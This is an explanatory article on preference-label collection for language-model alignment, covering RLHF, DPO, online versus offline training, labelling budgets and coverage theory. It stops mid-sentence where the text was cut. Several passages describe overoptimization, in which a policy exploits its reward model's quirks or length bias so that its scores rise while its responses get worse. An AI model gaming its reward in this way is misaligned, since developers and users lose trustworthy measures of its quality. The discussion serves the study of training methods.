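# Choosing which response pairs to ask humans about during alignment training

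## How preference labels train a model, and what can be chosen

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose results most people first saw in ChatGPT, trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. This choice is called a preference label, and training adjusts the model to produce more of what annotators prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to two 2011 papers that inferred a goal from comparisons between behaviours instead of from numerical rewards.

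RLHF is now one of several methods used to train a model after pretraining. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides this training into imitation of example responses, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Preference labels matter most for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or helpfulness. Each label costs money, so a developer has to decide when to buy labels, whose responses to compare, which pairs to show and whom to ask. The central question is whether choosing carefully beats labelling one large batch of random pairs, by how much, and under what conditions.

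### From two responses to a trained policy

A freshly pretrained model only continues text. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta, continuing the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) mostly corrects this by training the model to imitate good example responses, which teaches it to answer questions and stop.

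Imitation requires someone to write the examples, though, and for qualities like politeness or creativity there is no single correct response to copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate responses than to write an ideal one. Their running example is the question of who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that offices change hands, so the reader should check. The annotator preferred the longer response, but the label does not record whether that was because of the name, the caution or the length.

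The standard pipeline then runs as follows, in the account that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The developer takes the SFT model, samples two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to each prompt $x$, and collects a label for each pair. To learn from the labels one needs an assumption about where they come from, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

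The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ for the prompt $x$. The function $r$ is the reward, a hidden score for how good a response is, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If one response has a reward of 3 and the other a reward of 1, the difference is 2 and annotators should pick the better one about 88% of the time. Rewards of 103 and 101 would give the same probability, so labels provide information only about differences in reward, not absolute levels.

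Nobody observes $r$, so the developer trains a reward model $r_\phi$ to estimate it. The reward model is normally a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Training adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response that won the comparison and $y_l$ is the one that lost.

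The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy $\pi_\theta$, which is the language model in training, writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the parameters $\theta$ towards

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

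Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the policy's own responses, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, also averaged over prompts, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is included because the reward model learned from a limited set of responses, and its scores are unreliable for responses very different from those. A policy optimized for high scores on such responses can get worse while its reward goes up, a failure called overoptimization.

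### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective by a shorter route. The trick is that the maximization above has an exact solution for any reward function $r$:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies them up for high-reward responses. $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But one can turn the equation round and solve for the reward, $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$, and the Bradley–Terry model only needs the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is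 a loss that depends on the policy alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The average now runs over the labelled pairs. The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ is the implicit reward, which is high when the policy gives a response a higher probability than the reference model does. If $\beta$ is 0.1, an implicit reward difference of 1 requires the policy's ratio of winner to loser probability to be $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the reference model's. A response may run to hundreds of tokens (the word fragments that models produce), so a shift of a few per cent in each token's probability is enough to produce this factor.

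Each update pushes the probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. The weight is large when the implicit reward is higher for $y_l$ and close to zero when it is much higher for $y_w$. However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, and Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall during DPO, the loser's further than the winner's. He adds that the lost probability may go to responses outside the dataset, which is one proposed reason why sampling new responses during training might help.

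### What one label can teach

Write a label as 1 if $y_1$ wins and 0 if it loses. If the chance of a win is $p$, the label has variance $p(1-p)$, which is greatest when the comparison is a coin flip and shrinks as the outcome becomes predictable. This number turns out to govern how much the label can teach. Liu and colleagues work it out for a reward model that is linear in some features of the response, $r(x,y)=\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is now a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text and $\eta$ is the list of weights to learn. One comparison then contributes

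$$p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top,\qquad \Delta\phi=\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$$

to the Fisher information, the standard measure of how tightly data pin down unknown parameters. For a fixed feature difference $\Delta\phi$, the numbers fall off like this:

| Reward difference | Chance that the better response wins | $p(1-p)$ | Labels needed to match one coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
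| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 14 |

A label on a pair with a reward difference of 4 therefore gives about a fourteenth as much information as a label on a pair with equal rewards. The same quantity appears in the DPO update, where the average squared weight on a pair is exactly $p(1-p)$ if the implicit reward predicts label probabilities correctly. Here $p$ is the probability that the labeler prefers the first response.

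The information from a comparison also depends on $\Delta\phi$, so two nearly identical responses teach the model almost nothing even though their predicted probability is close to 50%. The formula also assumes that annotators respond to reward. In a common extension that Liu and colleagues describe, a reliability factor $c$ multiplies the reward difference for each annotator, and the information then carries a factor of $c^2$. An annotator who guesses has $c=0$, so every comparison has a probability of 50% and provides no information. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which is irreducible randomness in people's answers, from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that more data would remove. A predicted probability of 50% can reflect either, and paying for more labels is worthwhile only when the uncertainty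 is epistemic.

Computing $p$ requires the rewards, which we collect labels to estimate, so any rule that selects pairs must use the current, imperfect estimate of the rewards.

### What labels cost

Gleave and Irving estimate the labor involved in collecting comparisons. An earlier project on summarizing Reddit posts used a little under 100,000 of them. At five minutes each, 100,000 comparisons would take about 8,300 hours, or about four years for one person working 40 hours a week with no weeks off.

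Hard material can take longer than the assumed five minutes. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) used deliberately hard questions about source documents, with long responses. Simply choosing between two responses took 419 seconds on average. At that rate, 100,000 choices would take five and a half years.

Labels also vary in price. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from a judge (a model that compares the responses instead of a person) costs less than a cent. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) derive a figure of $1.30 to $1.55 per human label from the crowdworker costs of a 2022 project, counting only annotators' labour. A developer might therefore pay from about $100,000 to over a million dollars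 for 100,000 human labels.

By Banerjee and colleagues' figures, $1,000 buys 769 human-labelled pairs or roughly 98,000 synthetic pairs labelled by a judge model for training a helpful assistant, including the cost of generating the conversations. They trained three open base models on each kind of data at matched budgets. Synthetic data did at least as well at every budget where they tried both, but its benefit mostly levelled off within a few hundred dollars. At $13,000, the best human dataset overtook the synthetic peak on helpfulness for two of the three models, but on summarization human data never caught up. These results are good evidence about what a small budget buys, but weaker evidence about the labels themselves, because the two kinds of data also contained different responses. A recent 8-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic responses, while the human labels came from existing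 datasets, some of them years old. A judge model also did the final scoring.

### The decisions, in order

*How often to collect.* A developer can gather every label before training starts, or train for a while, sample new responses and go back to the annotators. Going back depends on contracts and annotators' schedules. Lambert describes a typical commercial contract as about six weeks of weekly deliveries, and a contract of roughly $500,000 as small. Developers must also book annotators for subjects like mathematics weeks ahead. As a result, they often can't delay a batch until the policy is ready for it.

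Developers can choose which model generates the responses. Responses from the current policy are on-policy, and those from other models or older versions are off-policy. Lambert explains that for preference data, "on-policy" often means only that the responses come from the same family of models, whereas in reinforcement learning it strictly means that they come from the latest version of the policy. Many developers don't make this choice and instead reuse a public dataset.

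*Which prompts and pairs to label.* Sampling responses costs far less than labelling them. Eight responses to a prompt make 28 possible pairs, so 10,000 prompts yield 280,000 candidates, far more than most budgets cover. The baseline is to select pairs at random. Selection rules are meant to improve on this by ranking the candidates, for example by how much their labels would jointly narrow the uncertainty about all parameters (D-optimal design). Another option is to rank them by how much an ensemble of reward models disagrees, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games.

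*Whom to ask.* Annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and a judge can replace some or all of them.

These choices constrain one another. If the policy's eight responses are nearly identical, no selection rule will yield an informative pair.

### Three things called "online"

Much of the literature contrasts offline training, which uses a fixed set of labelled pairs, with online training. But "online" can refer to at least three procedures, which differ in what the developer has to pay for.

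| Procedure | Responses | Labels | How pairs are chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| New responses, frozen judge | Sampled from the current policy | From a judge or reward model that no longer changes | Usually whatever the policy produces |
| New responses, new labels | Sampled from the current policy | Newly collected from annotators | Usually at random |
| Active choice | New or from an existing pool | Bought only for the selected pairs | By a selection rule |

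Ordinary RLHF with PPO belongs in the top row. The policy writes new responses throughout training, but the reward model that scores them was trained on labels collected beforehand. Some variants of DPO similarly use a reward model to label new pairs during training. Kaufmann and colleagues, by contrast, use "interactive" and "online" for training in which people keep giving feedback while the policy learns. Rafailov and colleagues make a related distinction between problems where preference labels arrive online and the usual RLHF practice of using a fixed batch of labelled pairs.

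A result about one of these procedures does not establish the same result for the others. A developer with 50,000 labelled pairs might train one policy on them with DPO and a second on new responses scored by a reward model trained on the same pairs. If the second policy turns out better, the new responses helped, but the developer has not learned whether more labels would help, because both policies relied on the same ones. The reward model's errors also remain, and the policy has more opportunity to exploit them. Sending the new responses to annotators could correct such errors. To show that the added labels made the difference, the developer would have to compare the result with that of a frozen reward model scoring equally new responses. A comparison with the original fixed dataset would change both the responses and the labels.

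Active choice also needs to be compared with random selection from the same candidates, using the same number of labels. This can be done without new responses. Gleave and Irving tested selection rules on 92,858 comparisons that annotators had already labelled, hiding the labels and revealing only the 4,096 that each rule selected. This method compares rules cleanly and without new labelling, but they warned that it may understate what active choice can do, since newly written pairs might be more informative than any in the pool.

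## Deciding how often to collect new responses

*BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes labelling schedules with one number, $F$, the number of labelling phases in a training run of $T$ steps. A fixed dataset, labelled before training, has $F=1$, while continuous collection, with new responses and new labels at every step, has $F=T$. Values in between mean collecting in rounds, with $N/F$ labels per round for a total budget of $N$ labels.

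The argument for more rounds is that the responses in the dataset don't match the ones the policy writes. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, explain that the model that wrote the dataset may differ from the policy at the start, and that the policy then moves further away as it trains. Supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's responses reduces the initial mismatch but can't prevent the later drift.

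Human annotators can't label pairs fast enough for continuous collection. At the five minutes per comparison that Gleave and Irving assumed, one batch of 128 pairs takes more than ten hours of work, and a training run has thousands of batches. Researchers who study continuous collection therefore usually get the labels from a judge or a reward model.

### The online DPO loop

Guo and colleagues made DPO continuous by putting a judge inside the training loop:

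1. Draw a prompt $x$ from a fixed list.
2. Sample two responses from the current policy.
3. Ask the judge which is better, showing the pair in both orders and averaging the scores, because judges can favour whichever response comes first.
4. Take one gradient step on the DPO loss for this pair.
5. Go back to the start with the updated policy.

The parameters $\theta$ now affect the loss by determining both the implicit rewards and which responses the policy samples. Guo and colleagues ignore the effect on sampling and treat the sampled pair as fixed data. Each step is therefore an ordinary DPO update on a dataset that changes as the policy generates new responses.

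One experiment compared two policies trained from PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. The online policy was trained with the much larger PaLM 2-L judging its responses, and the offline policy was trained with DPO on existing human-labelled datasets. Human raters preferred the online policy's summaries of Reddit posts 64% of the time and the offline policy's 8% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. The online policy also won by 59% to 20% on helpfulness and by 60% to 4% on harmlessness.

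These margins are large, but the two policies differed in more than the freshness of their responses. The offline policy learned from human labels, while the online policy learned from a strong judge's labels and got far more of them. The online policy overtook the offline one on summarization after about 4,000 steps, or 512,000 labels at 128 pairs per step. That many human labels would cost about $666,000 at $1.30 each, the low end of Banerjee and colleagues' estimate. Another comparison also suggests that fresh responses alone probably don't explain the margin. RLHF trains on fresh responses too, but scores them with a frozen reward model. In a four-way comparison on summarization, raters picked RLHF only 6% of the time and online DPO 58% of the time.

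### One set of labels, used two ways

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a much better controlled comparison in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used four public preference datasets: Reddit summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue, and votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" model on the original labels and used it to relabel every pair. This model then replaced the annotators for the rest of the experiment and also judged the finished policies.

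The offline policy, with 770 million parameters, trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, a preference model of the same size first learned from those same pairs. The policy then wrote two new responses to each prompt, and the preference model chose the winner. Both policies minimized the same loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), which is a close relative of DPO:

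$$\Big(h(y_w)-h(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $h(y)$ is positive when the policy makes a response more likely than the reference model does. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the winner's $h$ and the loser's grows. The IPO loss is instead lowest when the gap is exactly $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 at the study's standard setting of $\beta=0.1$.

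The online policy's training signal came from a model fitted to the same pairs that the offline policy trained on. It had no extra labels, so any advantage had to come from how the two methods used the same information. In most reinforcement learning, by contrast, an agent that acts in its environment observes true rewards that a fixed dataset may lack.

Tang and colleagues plotted each policy's win rate against its KL divergence from the SFT model, so that they could compare the online and offline methods at equal distances from that model. Comparing them after equal numbers of training steps would have been unfair, because the two methods move the policy at different speeds. They measured the win rate on 2,048 prompts against a fixed policy that had trained online with the golden model itself. They tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline method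 but only one setting for the online method, which if anything favoured offline training.

Both curves rose and then fell as the policies overoptimized. But the online curve was generally higher at the same KL divergence, and its peak was higher on all four tasks. The difference was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two. Tang and colleagues' models were not state of the art even in 2024, so the size of the gap is mostly of historical interest, but their tests of what caused it remain more relevant.

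### What the tests ruled out

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because the policy sees a wider variety of responses. They saved every pair from an online run, 32 pairs at each of 4,000 steps, and used them as an offline dataset. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, as expected mathematically. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage disappeared and the results were close to ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where the shuffled data came much closer to the online result. On the other tasks, it mattered that the policy trained on each pair at about the time it was writing such responses.

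Low-quality responses in the original dataset were another suspect. The researchers took the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, sampled both responses in every pair from it, and had the golden model label them. An offline policy trained on this data barely improved on the SFT model. This contradicts the standard theory, in which the ideal result of IPO training is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,p(y\succ\mu\mid x)/\beta}$$

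Here $\mu$ is the policy that generated the dataset, and $p(y\succ\mu\mid x)$ is the chance that response $y$ beats one of $\mu$'s responses. The derivation implies that training should improve on $\mu$, however good $\mu$ already is. It assumes that the dataset covers every possible response, and Tang and colleagues suspect that this assumption is why it fails. The SFT model learns little about the responses it does write from excellent responses that it would almost never write. Offline training went better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model, which makes the data nearly on-policy early in training.

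A policy trained with DPO or IPO can also classify response pairs by predicting that the response with the higher implicit reward will win. The separate preference models did this better than the offline policies, reaching training accuracies of 70–90%, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. Among offline policies, accuracy on the dataset had little correlation with win rate. The online policies scored slightly below 50% on the same pairs but wrote better responses than the offline policies. Every policy became less likely to produce the winning responses, as Lambert describes for DPO, and the drop was largest in the offline policies.

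In one of the remaining two tests, the researchers replaced IPO with a loss that only imitates the winner of each pair. Online training kept its lead except on Chatbot Arena, but shuffled online data now did about as well as the online run. In the other test, they trained policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. On two of the three tasks they report, the larger policies got much closer to the online result with shuffled online data. The gap between online training and training on the original dataset shrank more slowly, and the researchers could not tell whether it would close. So the order of the data seems to matter most for small policies and for losses that push winners and losers apart. Having the right responses in the dataset matters in more cases, but a developer can only get those responses by running the online procedure first.

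### How stale the responses can be

Tang and colleagues also used the replayed data to test partial staleness by shuffling the online pairs to varying degrees. Performance showed no visible drop with a small amount of shuffling, but fell sharply with more. Training evidently still works with responses from a slightly older policy, which helps when teams have to wait for annotators.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this tolerance in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. Their "semi-online" DPO generates responses with a copy of the policy that is updated only every $s$ training steps. With $s=1$ the procedure is fully online. In the offline case the copy never changes, so all the responses come from the initial model. This avoids a weakness of many comparisons, in which the offline responses come from an unrelated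 model.

For general instructions, a reward model scored several responses to each prompt, and the best and worst formed a pair. For mathematics, a program checked the answers and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard columns below give scores on two general-instruction benchmarks, judged by GPT-4o. Math500 is a set of mathematics problems.

| Copy updated | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard score | Math500 accuracy |
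|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO training | 32.0% | 27.8 | 47.4% |
| Never (offline) | 39.4% | 38.2 | 53.7% |
| Every 100 steps | Unstable | Unstable | 58.9% |
| Every 10 steps | 61.1% | 43.0 | 57.2% |
| Every 5 steps | 58.5% | 49.8 | Not reported |
| Every step (online) | 62.8% | 50.4 | 58.7% |

On mathematics, updating every 100 steps worked as well as updating every step. On general instructions, updating every 10 steps kept most of the improvement over offline training, but training became too unstable at 100. Arena-Hard scores fell considerably at 10 steps, though a second judge, GPT-4-1106, scored the same two policies almost equally, at 59.4 and 60.1. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with the average for its prompt, did about as well as online DPO overall. Whether responses were fresh or stale mattered more than the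 choice between these two algorithms.

Collecting new responses every ten steps would still be demanding for human annotators. The instruction runs used 1,000 prompts and passed through them all every 32 steps, so a ten-step interval covers about 310 prompts. At five minutes per pair, 26 annotators could label one such round in an hour, but a full run of 1,500 steps would need 150 rounds. The reward model was also biased towards long responses, which led the policies to write longer ones. To counter this, Lanchantin and colleagues adjusted for length when choosing which version of each policy to keep.

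### Splitting a fixed budget into rounds

For a developer who pays per label, the most relevant test keeps the total number of labels constant and changes only the number of rounds. Xu and colleagues did this with Gemma-2b, a small open model, using about 10,000 pairs per task, with labels from a public reward model instead of human annotators. Their method, BPO, combines the extra rounds with a second change. Whenever new responses arrive, it also resets the reference model to the policy that generated them. The table gives win rates against human-written reference texts, averaged over three runs.

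| Method | Labelling phases | Reddit summaries | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 1 | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| BPO | 2 | 80.2% | 89.1% |
| Online DPO, fixed reference | Every step | 77.2% | 90.6% |
| BPO | Every step | 89.5% | 93.5% |

A single extra round of collection closed 8.2 points of the 17.5-point gap between offline DPO and continuous BPO on summaries, and 6.9 points of the 11.3-point gap on helpfulness. Fresh responses account for only part of each full gap. On summaries, continuous collection with a fixed reference model added 5.2 points, and resetting the reference added another 12.3. On helpfulness, fresh responses added 8.4 points and the reset added 2.9. Resetting helps because the penalty for moving away from the reference then keeps the policy near the responses in the current data, rather than near a much older model. A much better but fixed reference model did not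 give the same benefit.

The results also varied a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points for the offline win rate on helpfulness. The same reward model supplied the labels and scored the results, so a policy that exploited its quirks would have looked better than it was. I trust the direction of these results more than the percentages.

The value of extra rounds may also depend on the size of the budget. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (Kalisz, Simons and colleagues, 2026) compared online and offline DPO for Boltz-2, a model that predicts proteins' three-dimensional structures. A formula, rather than a person, scored each predicted structure between 0 and 1 by its similarity to the known structure of the protein calmodulin. Both methods could score the same number of structures. The offline version used all its queries on the original model's predictions, while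 the online version spread them over training and reset the reference model each time.

With 100 queries, the two methods did about equally well. With 500, the online method had a substantial lead, and with 1,000 its average score reached 0.71. The offline method stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget, which was worse than generating structures from the untrained model and keeping the best tenth (about 0.60). The experiment covers one protein and an oracle whose labels are always consistent, so its thresholds don't carry over to human labels. It does suggest that a very small budget leaves too few queries in each round for the policy to improve before the next one.

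### What developers do with human labels

The strongest evidence with real annotators comes from an early paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Anthropic repeatedly had crowdworkers compare responses from its best current policy, added the new labels to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy. Because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, Anthropic deployed several versions at once to keep the comparisons diverse.

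Anthropic's first comparison favoured the newer policy, but that policy also had about 20% more training data and better training settings. Anthropic therefore ran a controlled test with two 52-billion-parameter policies. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the original dataset. The other used a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the original dataset, from responses that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and from the newer policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

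Tang and colleagues kept the labels fixed and varied whether the policy trained on its own responses. In Anthropic's experiment, both policies trained on their own responses, but the labels used to train the reward model differed. Both changes helped, which suggests that a developer can gain from fresh responses even with old labels, and gain again by sending some of those responses to annotators. However, Anthropic tested only helpfulness. The added responses were also better as well as newer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of quality from the effect of newness.

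New labels get harder to predict as the policy improves. Anthropic's final reward model agreed with annotators on 74% of held-out comparisons from the original dataset, 70% of those between selected responses, and 67% of those from the newer policies.

Meta has since published a more detailed record of how quickly labels go out of date. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for chatting with fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, built on Llama 3.1 between January 2024 and April 2025. Annotators compared responses in batches, and each new reward model was trained on all the batches so far. On existing conversations, the September 2024 reward model picked the preferred response 72.5% of the time in its own batch, but only 56–58% of the time in the October, November and December batches. In live chats with annotators, its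 accuracy fell from 61% to 50–51%, close to chance.

Adding the December batch raised accuracy on that batch from 62% to 74% for existing conversations and from 55% to 67% for live chats, without hurting accuracy on earlier ones. The old labels were still worth keeping, but training on them alone gave poor accuracy on new comparisons. The conversations and the product changed along with the policy, so the poor accuracy reflects the age of the whole dataset, not just of its responses. Nie and colleagues also trained two policies from the same starting point, one on prompts from the latest model's conversations and one on prompts from earlier versions' conversations. In a test on users, the recent prompts increased the depth of engagement by 10.6% and its breadth by 1.6%. Meta wanted to increase engagement, but engagement may be a bad proxy for whether a response is honest or good for the user.

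Other disclosures give less detail about timing. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), both Anthropic and Meta's Llama 2 team typically collected new comparisons about once a week, and Llama 2's developers kept 1.5 million older open-source pairs in the training data throughout. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) reports that neither project made all its data and training details public. A weekly schedule fits the commercial contracts Lambert describes, whose six weeks of deliveries would allow about six rounds. Six rounds is far fewer than the semi-online experiments used, but more than the two phases that already helped in Xu and colleagues' simulation.

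Many developers combine a fixed dataset with fresh responses that no person labels. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, quotes the Qwen team's 2024 account of running DPO on a pre-compiled dataset and then on new pairs that a reward model selected. Apple collected a large set of preference labels to train a reward model before starting reinforcement learning, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on the continued training of frontier models, describes training on off-policy pairs before reinforcement learning to teach the model habits such as calling a search tool before answering.

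New responses can be collected when the policy starts to overoptimize its reward, rather than on a fixed schedule. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models With Online Natural Language Feedback*, researchers train against a proxy reward until overoptimization sets in, then stop, collect new feedback from experts and update the proxy. Overoptimization is hard to detect without constantly asking people, but Nie and colleagues found one warning sign after the twelfth version of their model failed. Its win rate against its predecessor had been 70.7% under a reward model trained on users' conversations, well above the usual 50–65%, but only 43.7% under one trained on internal conversations. Depth of engagement then fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide disagreement between the two reward models, as a sign that the policy has moved beyond what its labels cover.

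## Deciding which model should write the responses

The current policy can write both responses in a pair. A stronger model usually writes better responses, and a pool of different models writes more varied ones. A developer can also combine sources. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a way to do this with few resources, by generating one batch of on-policy pairs before training and mixing it into an existing off-policy dataset.

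The source of the responses can also affect the labels. *DCRM* (2025) separates datasets where a judge compares the two responses from those where the developer assumes the stronger model's response is better. All the experiments below use a judge or reward model to label the pairs.

### What the responses have to cover

Tang and colleagues suspected that poor coverage was why offline training on excellent responses barely helped. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, make this idea precise. They assume that the reference model wrote the dataset's responses. The dataset has *global coverage* if some constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ satisfies

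$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

for every prompt, every response and every possible policy $\pi$. For any response you name, some policy writes it every time, so the reference model must give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. *Local coverage* requires a bound of the same form, with a constant $C_\varepsilon$, but only for policies whose average KL divergence from the reference model is at most $\varepsilon$.

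Offline methods such as DPO need global coverage. To see why, take one prompt with three possible responses. The reference model writes $y_1$ and $y_2$ half the time each and never writes $y_3$. Annotators prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ 80% of the time, and $\beta$ is 1. The DPO loss is then lowest when the policy makes $y_1$ four times as likely as $y_2$, and all of these policies do so:

| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
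|---|---|---|---|
| Intended result | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Same loss | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Same loss | 8% | 2% | 90% |

Since $y_3$ never appears in a pair, the loss is the same however probable it becomes. If $y_3$ is an insult, the last policy produces it nine times out of ten and still has the lowest possible loss.

Song and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which even the absolute level of the implicit rewards is almost right. Suppose the implicit rewards for $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both 0.1 too low. The probabilities of these responses are then multiplied by $e^{-0.1/\beta}$, and $y_3$ gets the remainder, which is about 10% at $\beta=1$ and 63% at $\beta=0.1$. A real language model gives every response some probability, but if it gives $y_3$ a probability of one in a billion, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least a billion and any guarantee that depends on it is useless.

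RLHF with a frozen reward model avoids this failure because the policy's own responses enter the training. Once the policy starts writing $y_3$, the reward model scores it and the KL penalty applies to it. If no score exceeds $R'$ in size, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most $2R'/\beta$, so local coverage within that distance is enough. DPO's implicit reward has no such limit. Song and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, the two methods fall short of the best policy by at most

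$$\text{DPO: } C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{e}\qquad\qquad\text{RLHF: } C_{\varepsilon}\sqrt{e}$$

where $e$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. $C_\varepsilon$ is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ and can be much smaller. It can still be large, though. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the policy may move a KL divergence of 20 from the reference model, which leaves room for responses that the reference model almost never writes.

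The labels are the same in both cases, so a developer who trains offline has more reason to worry about which model wrote the responses. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, addresses part of the problem without new labels. It runs DPO on the fixed pairs, but also samples unlabelled responses from the policy and uses them to penalize KL divergence. For Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. PPO still did better on the same task, so the missing penalty doesn't explain all of online training's advantage.

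The example also treats the three responses as unrelated, whereas a language model can generalize from one response to another. In a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 shared features, Song and colleagues collected labels on half of them. DPO still raised the probability of the best response, which was in the unlabeled half. When they used 500 responses that shared no features, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen ones without any information about their quality. A dataset can therefore leave out some good responses, as long as it varies in the features that make responses good or bad.

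### How sampling affects the speed of learning

Coverage concerns what the policy can learn from its data. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) instead studies how quickly DPO learns under different ways of sampling responses. It tracks the error $\delta$, the true reward difference between two responses minus the implicit reward difference.

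With a uniform sampler, which draws both responses at random from all possible responses, $|\delta|$ is at most $0.588^T$ after $T$ training steps. This is linear convergence, in which each step multiplies the error by a roughly constant factor. Shi and colleagues also construct a case with three responses in which the uniform sampler converges no faster than linearly. Their mixed samplers converge quadratically, meaning each step roughly squares the error. For the version usable in practice, the bound is $0.611^{2^T-1}$. After five steps, the bounds are 0.07 for the uniform sampler and about 0.0000002 for the practical mixed sampler.

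The difference comes from the shape of the logistic function. DPO's gradient depends on errors in predicted preference probabilities, and when two responses are far apart in reward, a large error in the reward difference hardly changes the probability. The slope at a reward difference of $z$ is $\sigma'(z)=p(1-p)$, the same quantity that governs how much a label can teach. Sampling each pair in proportion to $1/\sigma'(z)$ cancels the effect, and

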